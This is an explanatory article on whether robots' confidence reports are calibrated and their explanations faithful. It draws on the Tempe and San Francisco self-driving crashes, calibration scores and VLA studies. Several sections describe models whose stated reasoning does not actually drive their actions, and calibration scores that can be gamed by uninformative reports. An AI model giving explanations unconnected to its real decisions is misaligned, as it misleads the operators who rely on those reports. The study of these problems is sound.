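# Calibrated Confidence and Correct Explanations as Requirements for Reliable Autonomous Robots

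## What does it mean for a robot's confidence and explanations to be correct?

An autonomous robot, such as a warehouse arm or a self-driving car, senses its surroundings and chooses its movements without a person steering it. Many of these machines also produce reports about themselves. A robot may report its confidence, which is the probability that a stated event, such as finishing the task, will happen. It may also give an explanation of why it acts as it does. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the event happens. Correctness is harder to define for an explanation, which can be right in one respect and wrong in another. People and other software rely on both reports when they decide whether to let a machine carry on, so an error in either can do harm. Two road crashes show a more basic kind of error, in the description of the scene that the car's software was using.

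On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label then alternated several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other", but it was never "pedestrian". Each change also erased the record of where she had been, so the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It reported no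 sensor or system failure during the trip. A machine's description of its situation can evidently be wrong throughout without any warning. The NTSB's timeline doesn't show whether the software was overconfident, because it lists labels and predicted paths but no probabilities. The wrong labels did not cause her death on their own. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip, and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed.

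In the San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian after its software misclassified the collision. A human driver in a Nissan had hit her and thrown her into the path of the taxi, which was run by Cruise, a company largely owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her at about 18.6 mph, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and then pulled forward some 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) later filed with California's utilities regulator an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent found that just before the impact, the car's lidar (a laser range-finder) could see only the woman's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car and registered a side impact, which called for pulling over out of traffic. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. In its *Equipment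 Recall Report* (2023), Cruise told the federal regulator that the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", and that with corrected software the car would have stayed still. The wrong description led the car to choose the harmful movement, though a mislabelled lane edge on its map contributed. A better description might not have prevented the first impact, which Exponent thought may have been unavoidable. Flickering labels, which were the problem in Tempe, played no part in the pull-over, because the software responded in the same way to every struck object that was not a vehicle. What Cruise's staff told or did not tell regulators about the dragging is a separate issue from the car's accuracy.

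### From sensor to movement

In both cars, the faulty description was a label that one piece of software passed to the next, which acted on it. Engineers have traditionally built self-driving cars and robot arms as a chain of this kind. Sensors take measurements, perception software turns the measurements into labelled objects, prediction software estimates where the objects will go, a planner picks a route, and a controller turns the route into steering or motor commands. Uber's car, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, carried one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras. The software used an object's label to assign it a likely goal. For example, a vehicle in a lane would normally follow the lane. The software predicted the object's path from its goal and past positions, and the planner steered clear of that path. The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated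 it as standing still.

An error early in such a chain affects every later stage, but investigators can trace it because each stage passes readable output to the next. That output allowed the NTSB to publish a second-by-second table of the Tempe crash.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) uses one neural network in place of the separate steps between a robot's cameras and the low-level control that moves its joints. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, define it as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. Their definition excludes systems in which a language model only selects from a set of ready-made skills. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study on a real robot arm, describes the three usual parts: an encoder that extracts features from the images,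 a language model that combines them with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into control signals. Training adjusts all three together. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) explains that the output for an arm is usually seven numbers per step: three for position, three for orientation, and one to open or close the gripper. The system no longer has a step where it must identify an object in words, such as "bicycle". Some developers have put words back by training the model to write a few sentences before it moves, which researchers call stated reasoning or chain of thought.

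Suppose a robot arm has to place a glass bottle on a rack. Before it moves, its screen shows "90% sure; the path is clear". The confidence figure and the explanation could each come from almost any part of the machine.

| Stage | Output, for the bottle | Where a confidence could come from | Where an explanation could come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Images, joint angles | Expected measurement error | A fault message: "glare on camera 2" |
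| Perception | "Bottle here, rack there" | Probability of the label | The image features behind the label |
| Prediction | Where nearby things will be | Probability that nothing enters the path | The expected motion: "the person is walking away" |
| Planning | A route for the arm | Estimated chance that the route works | The reason for the choice: "short route, no obstacle" |
| Control | Motor commands | Chance of staying within tolerance | The latest correction: "tighter grip after a slip" |
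| VLA, in place of perception to planning | Seven numbers per step | Probability of the chosen movement | Text that the model writes before moving |

### What "90% sure" has to mean

Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the standard definition. Call the reported confidence C, a number between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. The robot is perfectly calibrated if, for every value c,

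P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

The vertical bar means "given that". The bottle robot is calibrated at 90% if the bottle ended up standing on the rack in nine out of ten of all the placings for which the screen showed 90%. The placings at 60% must be counted separately.

A single broken bottle doesn't show that a robot reporting 90% confidence is miscalibrated, since one placing in ten should fail. A robot that never failed after reporting 90% would be miscalibrated because it would be underconfident. If a supervisor then set a rule that halts everything below 95%, the robot would stop good placings needlessly. A robot can also be calibrated without giving useful information about individual placings. If nine placings in ten succeed overall, a robot that always reports 90% is calibrated, but the operator learns nothing about the particular bottle being placed. Some of the usual calibration scores don't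 detect this problem.

The formula leaves open what Y stands for. Zollo and Zemel take it to be success at the whole task, but "90% sure" on the robot's screen could refer to at least four events:

- the object in the gripper is a bottle;
- the next small movement is the right one;
- the bottle ends up standing on the rack;
- nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt.

A robot can easily complete its task and still break something. For example, its arm can place a bottle perfectly on a rack while its elbow knocks the neighbouring bottle off.

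In a VLA, confidence in the next movement and confidence in completing the task are the easiest kinds to confuse, because many of these networks automatically produce a probability for the movement but none for the task. OpenVLA and RT-2, two well-known models, divide the range of each of the seven outputs into small steps, assign a probability to every step and pick the most likely one. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the seven chosen steps to get one confidence figure. If those probabilities are 95, 93, 92, 88, 86, 80 and 96%, the screen shows their average, 90%. Their product, 47%, is the chance that all seven are right if errors are independent, and the lowest of the seven is 80%. All three figures come from the same prediction, but none of these calculations gives the chance that the bottle will end up on the rack.

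The gap widens further over many movements. If placing the bottle takes twenty movements, each with a 90% chance of being right, and any wrong one ruins the task, the bottle reaches the rack about 12% of the time. A robot that watches the bottle and corrects its mistakes can do far better, so 90% could be too high or too low as an estimate of task success. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge that training ties the probabilities to the immediate action. They use the average probability as a stand-in for task success because a network tends to assign higher probabilities to its movements in familiar situations, where tasks also tend to go well. They test whether this average is calibrated rather than assuming it is.

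Specifying which event a confidence refers to also helps in analyzing the two crashes. Cruise's software correctly detected a collision but misidentified which side of the car it was on. Uber's software detected an object for more than five seconds, but it misclassified the object and, until the end, wrongly predicted its path. High confidence that an object was there would have been justified in Tempe, but it would not have helped.

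### Four ways for an explanation to be right

We cannot check an explanation against a count of successes. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) sort the questions people ask a robot into what, how and why, and regard why questions as probably the hardest and most important. "The path is clear" answers a why question, since it explains why the arm is about to take the short way to the rack.

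The answer is plausible if the operator finds it convincing, and grounded if the path really is clear. It is action-consistent if the arm then takes the direct route, as the answer implies, and faithful if the arm goes that way because the path is clear. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that action-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and that developers have mostly settled for it. Any of the four properties can hold while another fails.

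Suppose a second, empty bottle stands between the arm and the rack, and the network misses it because glass is hard for cameras to see. The screen shows "the path is clear", an operator across the room sees no reason to doubt it, and the arm drives into the bottle. The explanation was plausible and action-consistent. It was also faithful if the arm went straight because the network missed the bottle. It failed only on grounding, because the path was not clear. The Cruise crash was similar. If the car had put its processing into words, "side impact, so pulling over" would have correctly explained why it moved but misdescribed the collision.

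If the second bottle is removed, the path is clear, as stated on the screen, but the arm still swings wide. The explanation is grounded because its claim about the world is true, but it is not action-consistent because the movement does not fit that claim. The mismatch matters because a colleague who read the screen and stepped back from the direct route may be standing where the arm is going.

An explanation can be plausible, grounded and action-consistent and still have nothing to do with why the robot moved. Suppose a robot arm takes the direct route to a rack and explains, correctly, that the path is clear. Suppose also that the arm went directly to the rack in every demonstration the network learned from, and the network would now send it that way even if something stood in between. Watching this one placement won't reveal the problem, but changing the scene can, for instance by putting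 a box in the way. If the explanation changes to "the path is blocked" and the arm still drives straight on, the path was not what steered it. If the explanation is still "the path is clear", the network has missed the box, and the test reveals little about faithfulness. Foutter and colleagues give a driving example in which a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model justifies changing lanes by citing the obstruction and the free lane beside it. If the tree is removed from the image, a model whose justification was faithful should continue straight on.

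Their notation shows why a text can float free of the movement it accompanies. Write o for what the robot observes, z for the text and a for the action. A model that writes before it moves has the form

π(a, z | o) = π(a | z, o) · π(z | o)

where π is the probability that the model gives to its outputs. The last factor is the model writing a text about what it observes. The factor before it is the model choosing a movement, and there the observation appears a second time, next to the text. The image can reach the arm through the words or around them. In a strictly faithful model, as Foutter and colleagues define it, only the route through the words would be open: overwrite "keep lane" with "turn right", and the car must turn right.

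That is hard to verify at scale, so they also consider a weaker check, on whether each step fits the one before, from scene to justification to manoeuvre to actual path. A faithful model always passes if the judge of fit makes no mistakes, but an unfaithful one can also pass by computing its movement separately from the text and producing a text that happens to fit. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a driving model whose text agreed well with its driving, although the meaning of the text did not cause the car's movements. Such a text may still improve the driving. Foutter and colleagues call reasoning that helps performance "functional", and keep that separate from whether it is faithful.

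Explanations that are faithful but not plausible are discussed less often, but the San Francisco car is an example. Exponent found that the car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which put the car into a degraded state and triggered an immediate stop. "Stopping because one wheel is rotating differently from the rest" would have been faithful, grounded and action-consistent, but it would have sounded absurd to a bystander who could see a person under the car. Even an explanation that is true in all its parts can be a poor guide to the situation if, like this one, it leaves out the most important fact.

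### One decision, two reports

The bottle robot's operator must decide whether to let the arm move or stop it, and the robot's confidence and explanation inform that decision in different ways. The 90% is a success rate for a whole class of placings, so the operator can't use it to tell whether this one will succeed. "The path is clear" is a claim about this placing, and the operator can check it by looking. An operator who sees a second bottle in the way should stop the arm, however well calibrated the 90% has been over the past year. The explanation gives no information about how often arms with equally good reasons have broken things, so the operator needs the 90% figure for that.

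A fault in one report also spoils the use of the other. If the explanation is unfaithful, an operator who looks and finds the path clear has checked something that doesn't affect where the arm will go, yet becomes more confident. If the confidence number is inflated, a true and faithful explanation makes it more believable than it should be. This argument for requiring both is strongest where a person is in the loop, since a person can look at the rack. A planning program or a safety monitor, which Zollo and Zemel also list among the users of confidence, will often have only the number.

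People may not be sceptical of what a robot tells them, either. Sakai and Nagai describe a common belief that a robot will not lie and that its knowledge is always correct. They add that such beliefs change with experience, though people may well have that experience only when something breaks.

Correct confidence and explanations do not make a robot's actions safe. A robot that correctly reports a 50% chance of success before placing each bottle will still break about half of them unless something stops the arm. In the Tempe crash, the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had worried about false alarms, so they had designed the car to wait one second after any such detection before braking, without alerting the operator when the wait began. Preventing the collision would have required harder braking than the design permitted, both at the start of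 that second and at the end. The design also did not allow full braking just to soften an impact, so after the wait the software sounded an alarm and issued a plan to slow gently. The data do not make clear whether the car began to carry out that plan before the operator took the wheel. The pause was the same length whether a hazard was nearly certain or doubtful. A calibrated probability that the hazard was real might have let the engineers skip the pause in the clearest cases, but they would still have had to write the rule that applied the brakes.

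## How is a robot's calibration measured, and what does a good score miss?

To measure calibration, an evaluator records the robot's confidence in each of many trials and whether the trial succeeded, then computes a few standard scores from these records. Zollo and Zemel used 500 simulated trials for each set of tasks, because running thousands of trials on physical arms would have been slow and expensive. The scores measure different things, and a robot that always reports the same confidence can get a perfect result on the best-known one.

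### The standard scores

Let N be the number of trials, cᵢ the confidence reported on trial i, and yᵢ the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success rate. A robot may never report exactly 83.2% twice, so the evaluator sorts the trials into bins of similar confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |s_b − c_b|

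where the sum runs over the bins, n_b is the number of trials in bin b, s_b is the share of them that succeeded and c_b is their average confidence. A perfect score is 0. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and success rate on the vertical. A calibrated robot's points lie on the diagonal and an overconfident robot's points lie below it. Unlike the ECE, the diagram shows where on the scale the errors are and in which direction. It should also show how many trials each bin holds, or a reader can't tell a real gap from bad luck.

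The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) need no bins, because they compare each confidence with its own outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln cᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − cᵢ)]

Lower is better for both the Brier score and NLL, but they differ most on confident failures. If a robot reports 90% confidence and then fails, the failure adds 0.81 to the Brier sum and 2.3 to the NLL sum. At 99.9% confidence, it adds 0.998 and 6.9, and at 100%, it adds 1 and infinity. When Zollo and Zemel used the highest of the probabilities that a model gave to the parts of its movement, instead of their average, the mean Brier score rose only from 0.141 to 0.148, while the mean NLL rose from 0.52 to 2.01.

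AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5 on average. Halving all of a well-calibrated robot's confidences would ruin its calibration but not change its AUROC, because their order would stay the same.

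### Two groups of a hundred trials

Suppose a robot reports 90% confidence on 100 trials and succeeds on 70 of them. On another 100 trials it reports 60% confidence and succeeds on 60. The gap between confidence and success rate is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second, so the ECE is the average of the two, 0.10. For the Brier score, the squared error in the first group is 0.01 for each of the 70 successes and 0.81 for each of the 30 failures, which averages 0.25. The second group averages 0.24, so the Brier score for all 200 trials is 0.245.

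The robot could easily remove the calibration error in two ways. It could report 65%, its overall success rate, on every trial, or it could keep the groups separate and report 70% where it used to report 90%.

| Reported confidence | ECE | Brier score | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% (original) | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.719 | 0.555 |
| Always 65% | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.647 | 0.5 |
| 70% and 60% (corrected) | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.555 |

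The last two robots have the same ECE, although one of them has discarded the only information it had. The Brier score and NLL are slightly better for the corrected robot. The difference is small because the two groups' chances, 70% and 60%, are close.

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give a standard decomposition that explains the Brier column. Write η for the success rate among trials with the same reported confidence C. Then

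Brier = average of (C − η)² + average of η(1 − η)

The first term is miscalibration. The second is the uncertainty that remains after grouping the trials by reported confidence. The original robot's score of 0.245 is the sum of 0.02 from miscalibration and 0.225 from remaining uncertainty. Relabelling 90% as 70% removes only the 0.02. To reduce the 0.225, the robot needs better evidence about individual trials, such as a view of the bottle starting to slip.

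Used alone, the expected calibration error (ECE) rewards a robot for uninformative confidence reports, as *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, also points out. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove that replacing all of a predictor's reports with their average never worsens its score, on any sample, under any calibration measure known before their own. A developer trying to lower a robot's ECE could therefore do so by making its reports less informative. Hartline, Hu and Wu's measure removes the incentive to misreport, in the sense that reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected error.

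*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as they carried out simulated household tasks. After each step, the models judged whether it had brought progress, no change or a setback, and stated how sure they were of that judgement. A simple mathematical correction reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's ECE from 20.4% to 0.03%, by far the lowest in the comparison, but all its corrected confidences fell in one bin. Its raw AUROC was 53%, hardly better than chance, and the correction could not improve this because it kept the confidences in the same order. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore have selected the model that was worst at telling its right judgements from its wrong ones.

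The Brier score, where lower is better, also needs a baseline because it depends on how often the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds at rate p and always reports p as its confidence scores p(1 − p). In one of Zollo and Zemel's task sets, the model UniVLA succeeded 97.2% of the time and OpenVLA 82.8%, so always reporting those rates would have scored 0.027 and 0.142. UniVLA's actual score of 0.064 was better than OpenVLA's 0.150, but worse relative to its baseline.

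### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose a failure costs 100, a success costs nothing, and asking a person costs 5 and always resolves the problem. If the chance of success is p, acting costs 100(1 − p) on average. Acting is cheaper than asking when

100(1 − p) < 5, that is, when p > 0.95

Now suppose the robot reports 97% confidence on trials where it succeeds 80% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of 3 from acting, which is less than the loss of 5 from asking, so it acts. The true expected loss from acting is 20, so on average each such decision loses 15 more than asking would, and a hundred lose 1,500 more.

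Underconfidence is less harmful in this example. A robot that reports 90% when the truth is 99% will ask, for a loss of 5, when acting would have had an expected loss of only 1. With these penalties, underconfidence adds at most 5 to the expected loss on a trial, while overconfidence can add up to 95. Reporting 99% when the truth is 96% adds nothing, because both are above the threshold for acting.

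Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove a general limit on this waste. In the units of the example, acting on the reports as though they were true can waste at most 100 times the ECE per trial. The gap between 97% and 80% allows a waste of up to 17, and the actual waste was 15. This limit is a good reason to care about ECE, but it only measures waste against the best use of the same reports. A robot that always says 65% can therefore have no waste by this measure, no matter how much a more informative robot would save.

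Real decisions involve more than two penalties. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds for when a robot should carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear, harmless one. If the instruction must be either unsafe or clear and harmless, the robot should carry it out only when the chance that it is clear and harmless exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. If the only risk is that the instruction is ambiguous, and the penalty for getting that wrong is 5, the threshold is 83%. Derner says the penalties express a preference rather than an estimate, so the thresholds depend on the operator's judgement.

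How confident a robot should be before it acts without asking depends heavily on the penalty for asking. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) considers a robot that has just failed and must either trust its own diagnosis or ask a person. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to a retry, an extra 10 to a wrong repair and 3 to a question, and assumes that the person answers correctly only 80% of the time. The robot should then act on its diagnosis when that diagnosis has more than a 59% chance of being right. This threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and drops to 24% if it is 6. At 10, the robot should never ask.

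The six vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this arithmetic, and their stated confidence carried almost no information about whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna recommend replacing it with each model's measured accuracy on each type of failure. The robot then becomes a constant reporter, giving the same number for every failure of a given type. That number is enough to decide whether the robot should generally ask after dropping an object, but it can't identify which diagnoses are wrong.

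### What a good average hides

Suppose a robot reports 80% confidence on each of 400 placements. It succeeds on 270 of 300 with cardboard boxes and on 50 of 100 with glass bottles. That makes 320 successes in 400, so the ECE is zero, even though the robot is 30 points overconfident about glass. Changing the bins would not reveal this, because every trial has the same reported confidence, so the evaluator has to score the bottles separately.

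*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) found uneven errors of this sort in models that classify patients' conditions, with substantially higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative one, whatever the number of bins. For robots, it makes sense to group trials by something known beforehand, such as whether the object is made of glass. Grouping them by outcome would make even a perfect forecaster look miscalibrated, because the failed trials have a success rate of zero by definition.

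Bins can also hide errors. If the 60% group in the earlier example had succeeded in 80 of its 100 trials, the robot's confidence would be 20 points too low on that half of the trials and 20 points too high on the other half. With separate bins, the ECE would be 0.20. With one wide bin, the average confidence and the success rate would both be 75%, so the errors would cancel and the ECE would be 0.

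Using more bins exposes such cancellations, but it leaves fewer trials in each bin, so chance has more effect on each bin's success rate. The ECE counts every gap between confidence and success rate as positive, so these chance errors add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that 200 samples in 15 bins systematically produced a large ECE. Zollo and Zemel's 500 trials in 12 bins leave about 42 per bin. If a perfectly calibrated robot succeeds around 80% of the time, its confidence and success rate would differ by about 5 percentage points in a typical bin of that size, so the plain formula would give it an ECE of about 0.05. I wouldn't read much into differences smaller than that.

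No single number of bins suits every test. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works out the trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities. In his example, 5,000 samples support at most 303 bins at the chosen error risk, and halving the samples would cut that maximum to a quarter. Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that each hold the same number of trials, which Zollo and Zemel used. The choice of bins matters especially when a model keeps repeating a few round numbers. For a language model whose confidence scores clustered at 90, 95 and 100%, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that going from 10 to 20 bins changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value.

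More data doesn't fully solve the problem either. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a proof that if confidence can take any value within some range, no method of estimating ECE is guaranteed to be accurate, however many trials it uses. The proof allows for success rates that vary wildly between neighbouring confidences, which is unlikely in practice. It does not apply to a robot that reports only a few fixed values, because the success rate at each value can be estimated from repeated trials.

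Chatterjee and Barber's alternative, rankECE, doesn't use bins. It sorts the trials by confidence, subtracts each trial's confidence from its outcome, multiplies each difference by its neighbour, and averages the products. For a calibrated robot, the products average out to zero. Where the robot is overconfident, neighbouring differences both tend to be negative, so their product tends to be positive.

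The trials that matter most for safety may barely affect any of these averages. Suppose the robot acts without asking only when its confidence is above the 95% threshold, and only 20 of 500 trials qualify. If it reports 97% confidence on those trials but its true success rate is 80%, they add 0.17 × 20/500, or about 0.007, to the ECE, which is easy to miss. Checking the 20 trials separately is better but still gives weak evidence, because a robot with a true success rate of 90% would complete all 20 about 12% of the time.

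Rossellini and colleagues propose a score called Cutoff Calibration Error that is better suited to evaluating confidence thresholds. It measures the largest total error over any range of confidence, such as everything above 95%, and evaluators can estimate it reliably. But it also weights each range by the share of trials in it, so a robot can score 0.01 and still have a 25-point calibration gap in a range that holds 4% of the trials.

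### When in the task?

A robot's confidence changes as it works, so its calibration score depends on when that confidence is measured. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration improved sharply until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. The late decline occurs because the network can still be quite sure of its next movement when the task may have no chance of success, such as after a bottle has fallen over.

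The scores also depend on how the evaluator combines the confidence readings. When Zollo and Zemel averaged all the readings so far, the Brier score improved throughout the task while the ECE generally got worse. The average was far too high on failing runs, but it separated them from successful runs better, so an evaluator who looked only at ECE would have rejected the more useful signal.

The halfway point of a run is also unknown until the run ends. In the simulator that both robot studies used, a run stops when the task succeeds and otherwise continues until time is up. A run's length therefore reveals its outcome, and a predictor whose estimate of failure simply rose with time could look like a good failure detector. To avoid this, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compute AUROC only up to the length of each task's shortest run. They also compute the Brier score separately at successive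 points in a run and compare it with the score from always predicting the average success rate. Several existing predictors did little or no better than this constant prediction.

### Is it enough to rank risk?

If a robot only needs to know when to stop, it is sometimes enough that it assigns lower confidence to risky moments than to safe ones. An operator who has time to check one run in ten can check the tenth with the lowest confidence, without using any probabilities. Zollo and Zemel sketch a similar rule for a task with a wine bottle, in which the robot halts if its confidence is in the lowest tenth for that stage of the task and the gripper is close to an object. In one run the rule would have stopped the arm before it knocked the bottle over, but in another it would have interrupted a grasp that was going to succeed. But a quota flags the same share of runs whether the robot fails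 2% or 40% of the time.

To decide when to stop by weighing the consequences, a robot also needs to know where the threshold lies on its confidence scale. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule, a classic 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, but it changes between 78% and 82%. A ranking alone can't show which side of the threshold a probability falls on.

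The original and corrected robots in the table rank their trials identically. If the penalty is 100 for a failure and 20 for asking, the confidence threshold for acting is 80%. The original robot acts on its "90%" trials, for an average penalty of 30, while the corrected one asks, for a penalty of 20. If the penalty for asking is 33, the threshold is 67%, and the overconfidence does no harm because both robots act on the higher-confidence trials and ask about the others.

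A developer can find the threshold by running the robot many times and looking for the raw score at which success drops to 95%, which in effect calibrates the robot at a single point. The success rate near the threshold is the one that matters, and it is easy to confuse with the average for all trials above the threshold. That average may be 97% while trials just above the threshold succeed only 85% of the time, and in those cases the robot would do better to ask. The threshold also becomes out of date when the costs change, for instance when the robot moves from plastic bottles to glass ones. Derner argues that with calibrated probabilities, the operator can simply enter the new costs. A planner that multiplies the chances of several steps also needs calibrated probabilities, as does a person deciding whether to do the job by hand.

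A robot's confidence may be a poor guide to when it should stop, even if its AUROC is good. Over a mixed set of tasks, a robot can score well just by being less confident on hard tasks than on easy ones, which doesn't help it decide whether to stop in the middle of a run. Yang and colleagues therefore also computed AUROC within individual runs, and it fell from 61% to 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5's step-by-step judgements.

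Confidence can be calibrated and still fail to discriminate between instructions a robot should carry out and those it shouldn't. Derner tried taking a language model's confidence from a vote among ten sampled answers, which was often unanimous. Calibration can assign only one probability to a unanimous vote for "clear", so the robot carries out either all such instructions or none of them. With two of the six model configurations, the robot never carried out a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk helped distinguish the instructions and fixed the problem on every test set.

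## Are current robots well calibrated, and can their confidence be corrected?

Most robot models that researchers have tested are not well calibrated. Researchers can use a robot's recorded successes and failures to correct much of the error, but so far this has worked mainly on the same robot in similar surroundings. The evidence comes largely from simulators. The few tests on physical robots mostly involve arms that pick things up, and some of these tests don't check probabilities.

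### Confidence from action probabilities

Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows household instructions such as opening a drawer. They used four suites of ten tasks and ran each task from 50 starting arrangements, for 500 trials per suite. They also tested two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites each, for a total of 22 model-suite pairs. For the main results, they measured confidence before the arm moved by averaging the probabilities of the chosen action tokens, the discrete values that make up a movement.

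The table shows the success rate and ECE of the uncompressed models. LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks, such as putting two groceries in a basket.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 83%, 0.088 | 88%, 0.060 | 76%, 0.151 | 53%, 0.381 |
| MolmoAct | 86%, 0.113 | 94%, 0.046 | 85%, 0.129 | 77%, 0.175 |
| NORA | 89%, 0.099 | 96%, 0.210 | 88%, 0.065 | 67%, 0.184 |
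| UniVLA | 97%, 0.162 | 96%, 0.082 | 96%, 0.116 | 93%, 0.134 |

For OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration was better wherever the success rate was higher. NORA and UniVLA didn't follow this pattern, and NORA had its worst ECE on the suite where it succeeded most often. NORA failed only 4% of its trials on that suite, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its ECE of 0.210, and the rest must be underconfidence.

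Zollo and Zemel suspect that the models' designs explain the difference. In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, each token stands for movement in one dimension, and training sets the token probabilities directly. UniVLA picks four codes from a set of 16, and a decoder turns them into a movement. NORA compresses several movements into one string. The probability of a code may be less closely related to whether the arm succeeds. The study didn't test this explanation by changing one design feature at a time. Compressing OpenVLA's weights to 8 or 4 bits made little difference to its ECE.

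The models look worse on Brier score than on ECE. In all 22 pairs, the model scored worse than it would have by always reporting its average success rate for the suite. On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA scored 0.398, while always reporting 53% would have scored 0.249. The comparison is a little unfair because the success rate is known only after testing, but an operator with a test log could have used that rate in place of the model's probabilities and scored better.

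Zollo and Zemel also replaced all the confidences in each pair with their average. This generally changed the Brier score only slightly, so differences in confidence between trials evidently carried little information about which trials would fail, at least before the arm had moved.

### Why certainty can outlast the task

Confidence becomes more informative once the arm is moving. Zollo and Zemel tracked the confidence of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version across three task suites, and the gap in average confidence between successful and failed runs tended to be widest about halfway through. In one run, the arm failed to place a wine bottle securely on a rack. The model's confidence fell as the gripper closed on the round glass, recovered once the arm was carrying the bottle, and fell again as the arm began to set it down.

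By the end of a run, the gap had mostly closed again, because the network can still assign a high probability to its next movement after the task has failed. These networks learn by imitating demonstrations, so the probability they assign to a movement reflects how likely a demonstrator would be to make it in that situation. If demonstrators nearly always drew the arm back from positions like the current one, the network can assign 95% to drawing it back, even with the bottle on the floor.

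A robot can also be unsure which action to take when it is likely to succeed. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues imagine demonstrators who open and close an empty gripper at random while moving the arm towards an object. A perfect imitator would then be unsure about the gripper even when the task was certain to succeed. Better imitation would not fix this, because the demonstrations contain no information about which uncertainties affect success, so the robot needs records of its own successes and failures.

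### Rewordings and Platt scaling

Zollo and Zemel tried two lightweight corrections that leave the robot's movements unchanged. One of them doesn't require data on whether the robot's attempts succeeded. A language model rewords the instruction 20 times, for example by replacing "pick up" with "lift" or "grasp". The VLA produces a confidence for each version, and the robot reports the average. Its movements still follow the original wording.

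This reduced OpenVLA's ECE by about 40% on two suites, from 0.088 to 0.053 on Spatial and from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object, and by about 24% on Goal. These changes are small compared with the sampling error expected from 500 trials, but ECE also fell in all six tests of the compressed versions, and other ways of generating the rewordings gave similar gains. The other three models' ECE barely changed on the one suite tested, and MolmoAct's rose slightly.

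The Brier scores improved much less. OpenVLA's went from 0.150 to 0.145 on Spatial, which is still slightly worse than always reporting its average success rate. The rewordings also changed OpenVLA's first movement, which, excluding the gripper, matched the original exactly in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the suite, although the differences were usually small. Much of the averaged confidence was therefore for movements the arm never made.

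Platt scaling, the other correction, does use outcomes. It passes the raw confidence c through an S-shaped curve,

g(c) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αc + β))

and chooses α and β to give the lowest NLL on a set of recorded trials. Take the earlier robot that succeeded on 70% of its "90%" trials and 60% of its "60%" trials. The best fit is α = 1.47 and β = −0.48, which turns 90% into 70% and leaves 60% where it was.

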